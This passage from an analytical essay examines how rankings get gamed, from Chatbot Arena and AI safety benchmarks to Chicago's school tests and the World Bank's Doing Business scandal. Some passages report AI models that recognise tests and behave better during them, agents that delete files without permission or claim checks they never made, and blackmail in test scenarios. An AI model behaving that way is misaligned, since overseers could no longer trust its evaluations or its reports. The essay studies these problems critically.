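Suppose a company publishes a whistleblowing policy in January, earns credit for it in July, and trains its managers to follow it the next winter. The company deserves the July score if the indicator measures openness about the policy, but if it measures how safe staff are when they report a problem, the score is too high until managers follow the policy. Publishing early may help to bring that about, because staff can quote the policy to a reluctant manager, so the sequence as a whole is not just gaming.

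SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* avoids part of this problem because it scores only written commitments, but its criteria are detailed enough for a company to find the exact gaps in its framework. The company can then use the criteria to plan better risk management, or only to redraft the framework.

Evaluators can sometimes catch a gap between policy and practice by scoring the two separately. The Future of Life Institute has one indicator for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and another for its record with people who speak up. In July 2026 it called the quality scores for Meta's policy reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

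### A law that nobody can enforce

When a government passes an AI law without the staff to enforce it, an index that counts laws is right to record it, but a reader who takes the score as a measure of protection will be wrong. Wanting a higher score doesn't by itself make this gaming, since governments often legislate first and hire inspectors later. It is clearly gaming only if the government wants the score and has no plan to enforce the law.

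Some indices make it easier than others to raise a score without improving what it measures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers from S to D. For national safety research, a country reaches Tier B by meeting any one of three conditions, so one new institution or publication might be enough. Another indicator is whether foreign institutions have used a country's safety benchmark or dataset to evaluate models. A ministry can't meet that condition on its own, because a foreign institution has to find the work useful.

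### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented gaming dispute in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by how much people like their answers. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. Model A beats model B with probability

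1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 means winning about 51%.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and a model called Maverick took second place on Arena's leaderboard, which ranks models by human votes. Meta had submitted a different version from the one people could download. Its announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but Arena confirmed that Meta had customised the model to please human voters and complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" (Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

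Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Arena let companies test unreleased versions in private and publish a score only for the one they chose. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Eight of the team's 13 members worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, as they disclose. This is a reason to check their argument, which readers can do without having to trust the team.

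Any score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so a company that tests several versions and publishes only the highest score tends to publish one that luck has raised. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't rebut the argument, because a company that can choose between the two scores benefits from the noise.

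The size of the gain is the real crux. The copies had margins of about ±21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. If a company tests identical copies and publishes the best, statistical theory gives the average gain from luck alone:

| Copies tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

More votes reduce noise, and Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with one passage giving about 100 points for 10 versions and another about 50 for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers picked, and that this width determines the result. The objection is sound, because luck alone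 can't produce 100 points at Arena's level of noise.

Versions of a model usually differ, though. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Noise may account for some of that 38-point gap, but part of it could also be a lasting difference in how much voters like the answers. New votes reduce an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from voters liking the answers more. If Arena pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 votes to the first 3,000 would cut a lucky 11-point gain to about 7.

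Arena sees nothing wrong with that advantage, because part of its purpose is to help companies find the model that people prefer. This defence is reasonable if readers take the ranking as a measure of preference, but weaker if they take it as a measure of quality, because voters may prefer a confident, friendly answer to a correct one.

Companies can also train their models on the requests that Arena's visitors submit. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, with little gain on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.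 Singh and colleagues had already reported that ArenaHard's results correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation describes models in general and could easily weaken for a model trained on Arena's own requests. The experiment shows that companies could raise their scores this way, but it doesn't measure how much any of them did.

The two sides also disagree about whether the private testing was secret. Singh and colleagues call it undisclosed. Arena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several versions, which suggests the old wording hadn't made this clear.

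Arena has since become easier to check. In its reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Arena (2026) reports that it released its ranking code in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. It also records changes in method in a public *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), where it explains in an October entry why it replaced a crude rule for spotting agents' failed commands. Since July it has offered a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, which partly addresses the worry about confident wrong answers.

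Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was that Arena publish every score, including those of versions a company abandons. Arena did not accept this, replying that it publishes results only for models the public can use. Open code doesn't reveal how many private versions a company tested before a score was published.

More now depends on Arena's rankings. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year. In October Arena also began measuring safety with an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models over 90,000 real sessions on conduct such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have made checks they never made.

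### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also go up when nobody has worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tested how often this happens (*Safetywashing*, 2024). They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score per model. This score is the weighted sum that best separates the models (the first principal component), and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two orders agreed. A correlation of 100% means the orders were the same, 0% means they were unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

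| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Restraint in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |

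For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the ability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. That baseline is a little too low, because a benchmark usually correlates more strongly with a summary of 12 tests than with any single one. If the summary captures 71% of the variation, a typical ability test should correlate with it at about √0.71, or 84%. Even by that stricter standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA behave almost like ordinary ability tests.

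These scores aren't false, since more capable models do repeat fewer misconceptions. The problem arises when a company trains a bigger model and presents its higher TruthfulQA score as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A company can do this in good faith. The sycophancy result is also a reason not to assume that every aspect of safety improves with capability, since the more capable of these models flattered users more.

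The models in that study are now old, and newer results are more mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the team extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. General ability evidently doesn't move every safety score in the same direction.

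The same study found a benchmark on which a model could score well without any judgement at all. R-Judge asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and say whether each is safe. Its headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

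2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 real models with valid results. Nobody has accused a developer of exploiting this, but anyone who wanted to could.

A weak model can also look safe. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.89, the highest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare across three benchmarks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. The three benchmarks ranked the 18 models quite differently, so a company could truthfully quote whichever ranking suited it.

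*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) offers more support for using a single score. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found a general alignment factor: models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. Wang and colleagues found no such factor, though their 18 models are too few to rule one out. The results may differ because scenarios from a single team share a style and a scoring method, which can make behaviours look more alike than they are.

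Capability can't have moved the overall grades in the AI Safety Index very far. If reviewers weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, and a company's results on the four that are safety benchmarks rose by a full letter grade through capability alone, its overall score would go up by

1.0 × 4 / (9 × 6) ≈ 0.07 points.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and lower their emissions while it ran. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory tests measured the exhaust correctly, but the results didn't show how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

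AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that then behaves better than usual creates the same problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, while a model may pick up the habit in training without anyone intending it, but the company's score would still be too high. Researchers have responded by making tests look more like real use. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes one effort that made the surroundings of a test more realistic, which left the task itself as the main remaining clue. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it, so recognition makes a good score less informative but doesn't show that it is wrong.

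### What anyone has shown about the safety grades

Meta's customised model on Arena is a documented case of gaming. Private testing on Arena is also documented, but its benefit is disputed. There is no public case of a company giving false information or staging a practice to raise its AI Safety Index grade.

That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Columbia's class sizes also looked fine until Thaddeus counted them, which he could do only because the class directory was open to him. Outsiders can check some of what the Institute scores, such as benchmark results, published policies and signatures on voluntary codes. But they have nothing like the class directory for checking a company's account of its internal whistleblowing rules or of how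 it monitors models that only its staff use.

A company would find it harder to work out how to raise its score on this index than Temple's business school did with US News, because the Institute's reviewers choose their own weights, leaving no formula to work backwards from. But the company could still impress them with answers that are false or too generous to itself.

Lying has also become riskier for AI companies. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Law schools were more careful with the body that could punish them than with the magazine, and AI companies may now have a similar reason to be careful when they describe their frameworks to the Institute. The prohibition doesn't cover most of the survey,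 including most of its whistleblowing questions.

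## Neglect of what is not scored

Narrowed attention means shifting effort from what an evaluator doesn't score to what it does. It differs from gaming because the scored work is real. In 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had given her classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her performance rating. That was gaming, because her pupils' marks rose without their skills improving. If she had instead dropped essay writing to drill the tested skills, her pupils would have earned their marks but might have had a worse education overall. The law schools that cut need-based scholarships to attract applicants with high test scores made a similar trade.

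An audit that checks for false figures won't show that a government or company is neglecting unscored work, because the figures it reports are all true. To detect the neglect, someone has to measure the work that the evaluator left out.

### Rewarding one task out of several

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and workers would respond to a bonus. Their explanation is that most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bonus for one changes how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but lower quality or worn-out machines.

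Holmstrom and Milgrom use home renovation as an example. Delays are common and disruptive, yet few homeowners write a reward for finishing on time into the contract. They can measure delay but not care or good advice, and a builder in a hurry will skimp on both. Rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat fee is better than any bonus for speed if the unmeasured part of the job is essential and competes with the measured part for the builder's time.

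In less extreme cases, the best reward depends on how much unmeasured work it displaces. If an employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for a unit of the measured task is

value of the measured unit − (unmeasured units displaced × value of each).

Suppose a unit of measured or unmeasured work is worth 10, and each unit of measured work displaces 0.6 units of unmeasured work. The best reward for a unit of measured work is then 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4. If each unit displaced more than one unit of unmeasured work, the best reward would be negative, and the employer should discourage the measured work. If each unit instead added 0.2 units of unmeasured work, the best reward would be 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12.

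Unlike an employer, an evaluator of AI companies can't set the reward for a good score, which depends on how much customers, investors, staff and legislators care about it. But the evaluator still has to ask what other work companies give up to improve their scores.

The model also assumes that people do some work without reward, because they enjoy it or care about it. Otherwise there would be no unmeasured work to displace. Likewise, an AI company that does safety work only when someone scores it has no unscored safety work to neglect. Narrowed attention is a greater danger at companies that already do careful work out of public view than at companies graded F.

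### A company with 100 units of effort

Suppose a company divides 100 units of effort between scored work, x, and unscored work, y. Its safety is

√x + √y,

so the two kinds of work matter equally, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. A ranking adds a reward of r√x, where r measures how much the company cares about its score. The company now maximises

(1 + r)√x + √y.

At the best split, it gains nothing by moving a little more effort either way. That requires (1 + r)/(2√x) = 1/(2√y), or

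x/y = (1 + r)².

The last column of the table gives the total effort the company would need, at the new split, to be as safe as it was without the ranking:

| r | Scored / unscored effort | Score term, √x | Safety | Effort needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 55 / 45 | 7.40 | 14.13 | 100.2 |
| 0.5 | 69 / 31 | 8.32 | 13.87 | 104 |
| 1 | 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 | 111 |
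| 2 | 90 / 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 | 125 |

With r = 1, the score term rises by 26% while safety falls by 5%, so anyone who saw only the score would report a large improvement. A weak ranking, with r = 0.1, raises the score term by almost 5% and lowers safety by only about 0.1%, because near an even split the last unit of each kind of work adds about the same amount to safety.

If the ranking also makes the company work harder, safety can recover. With r = 1, safety returns to its level before the ranking when total effort reaches about 111 units, although the company then spends only 22 of them on unscored work, down from 50. Supporters and critics of rankings could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether rankings increase total effort or just shift it to scored work.

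The fixed total of 100 units causes the neglect. Suppose instead that the company could buy as much effort as it liked at a constant price, and that before the ranking it bought 50 units of each kind. With r = 1, it would raise its scored work to 200 units and leave its unscored work at 50, and safety would rise to 21.21. AI companies are closer to this case because they have plenty of money, but they can't quickly hire additional experienced safety researchers or get more of their chief executive's time.

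### Where the example could mislead

The example assumes that the company divides its effort perfectly before anyone ranks it. A real company may do too little of the scored work, especially if that work mostly benefits outsiders, as publishing test results does. If the company valued scored work at half its true worth, it would split its effort 20/80 between scored and unscored work, for a safety of 13.42. A ranking with r = 0.5 would move the split to 50/50 and raise safety to 14.14 with no extra effort.

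Adding the two terms also lets good work of one kind make up for poor work of the other, which is doubtful for some kinds of safety. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can remove its safeguards however thoroughly the company tested them. If safety were only as good as the weaker kind of work, moving from 50/50 to 80/20 would cut it by 37% (from √50 to √20). At that split, the company would need 250 units of effort in total to be as safe as before.

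In the example, the two kinds of work also don't help each other. In practice, staff who write a safety framework may discover that nobody is responsible for an important decision, and fix that too. If every four units of scored work also did the job of one unit of unscored work, a ranking with r = 1 would lead the company to put all its effort into scored work, but safety would fall by only 1.8%, compared with 5.1% in the original example.

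### Tests in Chicago's schools

It is hard to tell whether a ranking increases effort or just shifts it to what is scored, because the neglected work is usually not measured. Chicago's schools are a useful exception because pupils there took several tests, only some of which had consequences.

From 1996–97, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum standard in maths and reading to move up a grade. The city also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 pupils in total went on probation.

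*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared Chicago's results with the city's earlier trend and with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. Chicago's scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading relative to those cities. The maths gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

The pupils also took a state exam that the city didn't use for promotion or probation. It had fewer plain arithmetic questions and reportedly put more weight on problem-solving. Scores on it kept rising, but mostly no faster than before the policy.

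To find out why, Jacob compared how pupils in 1998 and earlier pupils had answered identical questions on the city's test. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills and by 1.7 on more complex ones. In reading, the gain varied little with the type of question, but it was 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 on the last fifth. This suggests that some of the gain came from pupils trying harder through to the end of the test.

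Teachers also seem to have moved effort towards maths and reading, where gains were two to four times as large as in science and social studies, which didn't count. But scores in science and social studies rose too, so the policy evidently added effort as well as moving it. The waiting-time targets in English hospitals had a similar result.

This evidence is stronger than the law school interviews because Jacob could compare the results with other cities and a second exam. Its main gap is that neither exam measured qualities such as curiosity or spoken communication, which critics of such tests expect teachers to neglect. Jacob also found more pupils in special education, whose scores were often left out of the school's results, but that changes who is counted, so it is a form of gaming rather than neglect.

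Chicago's teachers had more at stake than AI companies do. A school on probation could lose its staff, while no AI company has visibly lost customers or investors over a safety grade. The r in the worked example was therefore large in Chicago and is probably still small for the AI Safety Index, which limits both the good and the harm the Index can do.

### Official waiting times and real ones

Doing Business mostly scored what the law required of an imaginary firm that was assumed to obey every rule. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, outputs or outcomes observed in practice made up only 11.9% of the overall score's weight. A government could therefore work hard on the official procedure and neglect how officials carried it out.

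*How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the official times with the Bank's own surveys of real firms in over 100 countries. The median official time for a construction permit was 210 days, but firms reported an average of 59. Firms in the same country also reported very different times. In Ecuador, starting a business officially took 65 days. Of 265 firms there that had obtained an operating licence, the fastest tenth reported a day or less, and the slowest tenth 60 days or more.

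Strict rules seemed to bind only some firms. Firms at the 25th percentile of waiting times were predicted to wait 2.7 days longer for a construction permit in a country where it officially took 601 days than in one where it officially took 77. Firms at the 90th percentile were predicted to wait 130 days longer. In countries surveyed more than once, reported waits were as likely to lengthen as to shorten when the official time was cut. This result is the most damaging to the ranking because governments rose in it by cutting official times.

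*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) argues that strict rules and weak enforcement leave room for "deals" between firms and officials. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) finds that formal rules are only weakly related to practice, and even more weakly where the state is less capable. Where rules are already strict and the state is very weak, stricter rules are associated with less compliance.

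The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that official and reported times had a correlation of 23% for construction permits and 10% for electricity connections. In one country that had thoroughly streamlined its permits, firms said approval still required a meeting with an official who expected a bribe.

Part of the mismatch reflects a difference in coverage rather than a flaw in the index, because the surveys cover firms of every kind and the index describes one standard case. The overall score also had a 77% correlation with how burdensome managers found regulation. So Doing Business was a reasonable guide to which countries had burdensome rules, but a poor one to whether a particular reform had helped anyone.

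### Workers, taxes and the environment

Doing Business mostly ignored the benefits of regulation to workers and the public, so it gave governments little reason to work on them. An outside panel of economists describes how the World Bank tried to correct this for labour rules (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*). The index at first scored job protection as a cost, so a government could climb by weakening it. In 2010 the Bank took the labour indicator out of the ranking because it ignored the benefits of job protection. After that, neither weakening nor enforcing job protection improved a government's rank, and labour inspectors still had to compete for money and attention with reforms that did.

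In Bretton Woods Project's *Towards a World Bank Private Sector Development Strategy* (2022), a speaker says the Bank's evaluation found that the indicators didn't fully cover matters including competition policy, consumer protection and environmental concerns. In its review of research, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group warns that making it easier to start a business may have environmental consequences, and that some insolvency reforms may affect jobs. These warnings don't establish that the ranking caused any such effects.

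The evidence on taxes is more direct. Alfaro and colleagues report that some governments resisted sound advice from the Bank's experts because it conflicted with the index's emphasis on deregulation. World Bank directors and the International Monetary Fund's tax department told the panel about this problem, especially with the tax indicator. Their testimony is second-hand, but they dealt with the governments concerned. It also fits the finding by Doshi and colleagues that governments chose reforms strategically to raise their rank.

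Reforms aimed at an index sometimes also led to reforms that the index didn't score. Morocco set up a committee to coordinate its Doing Business reforms, and the committee later took on issues and regions outside the index, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. Indonesia's reform process led to a law that amended more than 70 others and went well beyond the scored items, but Afghanistan's agenda never went beyond the index. The evaluators caution that these spillovers can also spread a bad priority.

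### What the AI Safety Index can't see

The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a company might test carefully whether its model helps hackers and still have poor defences against hackers who want to copy the model.

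This omission may do little harm, because companies have their own reasons to guard model weights that were expensive to produce. But if a stolen model could help someone attack a power grid, the public would lose far more than the company, so the company may still spend too little on security. Other scorecards can fill part of the gap, and AI Lab Watch did score companies on how they secured their models against theft.

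Commercial incentives do less to protect safety culture, which the Institute admits it may undervalue. Safety culture includes whether managers welcome bad news and whether an engineer with doubts can delay a launch. One of the Index's 37 indicators covers whether staff feel able to report safety concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence, but the rest of a company's culture leaves few documents. Work on the scored items might even harm it if staff came to see safety as paperwork that another team handles, but the Index can't show whether this is happening.

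The Index's domain on current harms relies mostly on benchmarks and documented incidents. The Institute says this probably understates the scope of harm, because it misses much that is hard to quantify or trace to one company. Its examples include AI-associated psychosis, loss of independent thinking, effects on education and the concentration of power. A company could improve its benchmark results by training its chatbot to refuse more dangerous requests, while giving little thought to people who talk to it for hours every day.

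None of this shows that any company has moved effort away from unscored safety work. In a large company, different people may do the scored and unscored work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that rewarding the first doesn't distract anyone from the second. If policy staff answer the Institute's survey while security engineers protect the model weights, answering it doesn't reduce security work unless managers also move money or posts. Figures on each team's staff and spending would show whether effort had moved, but companies seldom publish them.

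Anthropic dropped its pause commitment seven months after the Index stopped scoring such commitments separately, which looks at first like a case of neglect. But had the Index kept a fifth, equally weighted indicator for them in the Safety Frameworks domain, it would have been worth at most

4.3 / (5 × 6) ≈ 0.14 points.

It is hard to believe that 0.14 points would have outweighed the pressure from competitors.

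### Does counting incidents punish candour?

A ranking can also discourage companies from revealing their failures. Suppose one company has six serious incidents in a year and reports them all, while another has ten and reports three. A count of public incidents would make the second company look twice as safe as the first. Managers at the first company might then report less, and evaluators and competitors would lose the chance to learn from the incidents it left out.

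The AI Safety Index's new indicator for serious incidents covers publicly reported cases of actual or potential harm, and how the company responded to each. A separate indicator, in the domain on information sharing, rewards companies for reporting serious incidents to governments and other developers. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, a company that lost a full letter grade on the first would lose

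1 / (9 × 6) ≈ 0.019 points,

and a full letter gained on the second would add

1 / (10 × 6) ≈ 0.017 points.

With equal weights, a company would gain about as much from candour as it lost. But the reviewers choose their own weights and grade whole domains, so it is impossible to tell from the published grades whether candour has hurt any company's results.

Two facts suggest that the penalty is smaller than a simple count would imply. Many incidents become public whether or not a company reports them. For example, the Future of Life Institute cites a growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and others alleging that chatbots encouraged users' self-harm before their suicides. Human reviewers can also recognise candour where a formula couldn't. The Institute lists as one of Alibaba Cloud's strengths that it disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their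 developers' intentions.

The penalty matters most for incidents that only the company knows about. Suppose a company would lose one point of reputation by reporting an incident, and three points if it kept quiet and a journalist found out. On average, it then loses less by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. That chance is probably lowest when a model misbehaves while only the company's own staff are using it, so outsiders are least likely to hear about those cases.

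### Strategies, institutes and inspectors

A government that wants a better AI readiness score can publish a strategy or open an institute, and a researcher abroad can easily find both. The same researcher will have much more trouble finding out how many inspectors a regulator has, whether they understand the systems they inspect, or how often they have made a company change something. An index built from public sources therefore tends to capture plans better than enforcement. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking had the same bias. According to the bank's Independent Evaluation Group, it often credited a reform when the government issued the law, before anyone had carried it out.

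The main indices score more than policy documents, but new policy still seems to be the quickest way to rise in them, as it was for Vietnam and Uzbekistan. A country that scores much higher for policy than for infrastructure may just be working in a sensible order, since a government usually has to plan a computing centre before it can build one.

The worked example assumes a fixed budget, which is more realistic for a small ministry than for a rich AI company. If the only ten officials who understand AI spend half a year on a national strategy, nobody is left during that time to learn how to inspect a model or write the rules for a regulator. The ministry also can't easily hire more people with these skills, because technology companies can pay them more.

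Enforcement is probably the worst thing for such a ministry to neglect. If AI laws work like the business rules that Kar and colleagues studied, they will change practice least in the countries with the weakest administrations, which may also have the most to gain in rank from passing them. The comparison isn't exact, because thousands of firms need building permits, while a regulator may have only a handful of large AI developers to watch. But those developers may be based abroad, and checking a model takes more expertise than checking a permit.

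Writing a strategy could also build capacity that the score doesn't measure. The officials who write it may become the country's first AI regulators, much as Morocco's committee grew beyond the reforms that Doing Business scored. A researcher could distinguish this from neglect by comparing the inspectors, budgets and completed investigations of countries that rose after publishing a strategy with those of similar countries that published none, three years later.

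## How political pressure bent the World Bank's Doing Business ranking

A government that wants a better rank can also pressure the evaluator, and an evaluator that needs the government's goodwill may change the data without being told to. In 2020 World Bank staff reported that colleagues had improperly changed data in the 2018 and 2020 editions of Doing Business, published in October 2017 and October 2019 respectively. The changes raised the scores of China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and lowered Azerbaijan's.

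The fullest account is *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), by the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired in January 2021 to find out who had caused the changes and why. The firm collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. It didn't recheck the data, because the Bank's own reviews had already found the irregularities. It also couldn't recover anything from employees' phones, which the Bank wiped when people left or changed devices.

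### China in the 2018 edition

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were running the campaign. Georgieva later told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals. China was uneasy about how the increase would change each country's share of the Bank. From May, senior Chinese officials also complained that China's rank of 78th didn't reflect its reforms. Kim told them that the method might need updating, but encouraged them to work on reforms that would raise China's rank under the existing method.

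On 11 October the Bank's Development Economics unit, which produced the report, sent Kim's office the final ranks, in which China had dropped to 85th. The unit's senior director explained that China had improved in absolute terms, but countries ranked close to it had improved more.

On 16 October a leader of the Doing Business team approved the report for printing with China in 85th place. The next day, Kim's aides met the leaders of the team and the unit. According to one manager, the aides were told that China's data were accurate but still asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's. Hong Kong ranked fifth on its own, and adding its data would have put China 70th. An aide then asked about Macao, but the team had no data on it.

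Georgieva took over on 18 October. She ruled out using Hong Kong's data for political reasons and asked for a different simulation. Doing Business normally took a weighted average of Beijing and Shanghai, and a team leader had suggested counting only the better-scoring city. A day later, the senior director reported that this wouldn't work because the same rule would raise other countries close to China in the ranking. *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018), an outside audit, lists ten other countries with data from two cities, including India, Brazil and Russia. The senior director suggested publishing the real numbers with a long explanation of China's progress.

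Instead, a small group of team leaders worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was then advising Georgieva, to find individual data points to change. They wanted items that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. A Chinese law on secured loans met both criteria because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had the same law, so giving China more credit for it wouldn't alter any other country's data. The group changed this item and two others, on starting a business and paying taxes. China returned to 78th, and the Bank published the report on 31 October.

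A change of method made to help one country also applies to others, and outsiders can see it. Changing a few of that country's data points is more precise and much harder to notice.

### How little the score had to move

China's published score was 65.3 out of 100, as the Indian newspaper Udayavani reported from the Bank's own review. The corrected score was 64.5, according to the news agency ANI. Seven places therefore depended on

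65.3 − 64.5 = 0.8 points,

or about 0.11 points per place.

A single yes-or-no judgement could be worth several places. The score for getting credit came from two checklists with 20 points in total, and credit was one of ten topics. If all the points counted equally, and so did the topics, one more point would add

100 / (20 × 10) = 0.5 points

to a country's overall score, or about four places in China's part of the table.

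Many countries' scores lay close together, as the law schools' did. The Center for Global Development (2018), a Washington think tank, compares Doing Business with the World Bank's governance indicators, which, unlike Doing Business, are published with margins of error. In those indicators, the margin for a country in the middle of the ranking, such as Ecuador, covers 20 to 40 places.

No one had to enter a plainly false figure, either. Suppose a country's score contains ten debatable judgements worth 0.25 points each, five too harsh and five too generous. Correcting all ten would leave the total unchanged. Correcting only the harsh ones would add 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 points, or about 11 places at China's rate, and each correction would be defensible by itself. This is why it matters that the group knew China's rank before it began its search.

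### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

Doing Business also listed the countries that had improved most. In the draft for the 2020 edition, Jordan came first and Saudi Arabia second. The year before, Saudi officials had complained to Kim that the team had refused to recognise many of their reforms. In September 2019 Djankov, by then a director in the Development Economics unit, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. One manager recalled him saying that the report wouldn't be credible with Jordan at the top because the country was under economic and social strain.

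Djankov sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, and the employee found the data correct. The team then looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's score instead. It gave the country an extra point on the legal rights checklist for its treatment of debts, and reduced its figure for the time firms spent complying with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed that figure too. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that with the correct data, Saudi Arabia would not have been the top improver, but the Emirates would have stayed 16th overall.

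Djankov suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the lawyers and other professionals who supplied the data. The team checked the country's reforms and confirmed most of them, but on his orders it left out those on three topics. The omission lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and took it out of the top ten improvers.

Djankov's suspicion was plausible. Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed contributors how to answer. The panel knew of no publicly documented case, but noted that Doing Business often relied on only one or two experts per topic in a country, so a government would have needed to influence only a few people. In Azerbaijan's case, though, the team had investigated the suspicion, and Djankov overruled its findings.

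He also brought forward a change in how the report scored the protection of minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The team had planned to consult governments first and introduce the change in a later edition. In the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), managers defend the new method as technically sound and consistently applied, but admit that it came too late and with too little consultation. They may well be right about the method, but he could still have introduced it early because it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

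### Why staff made the changes

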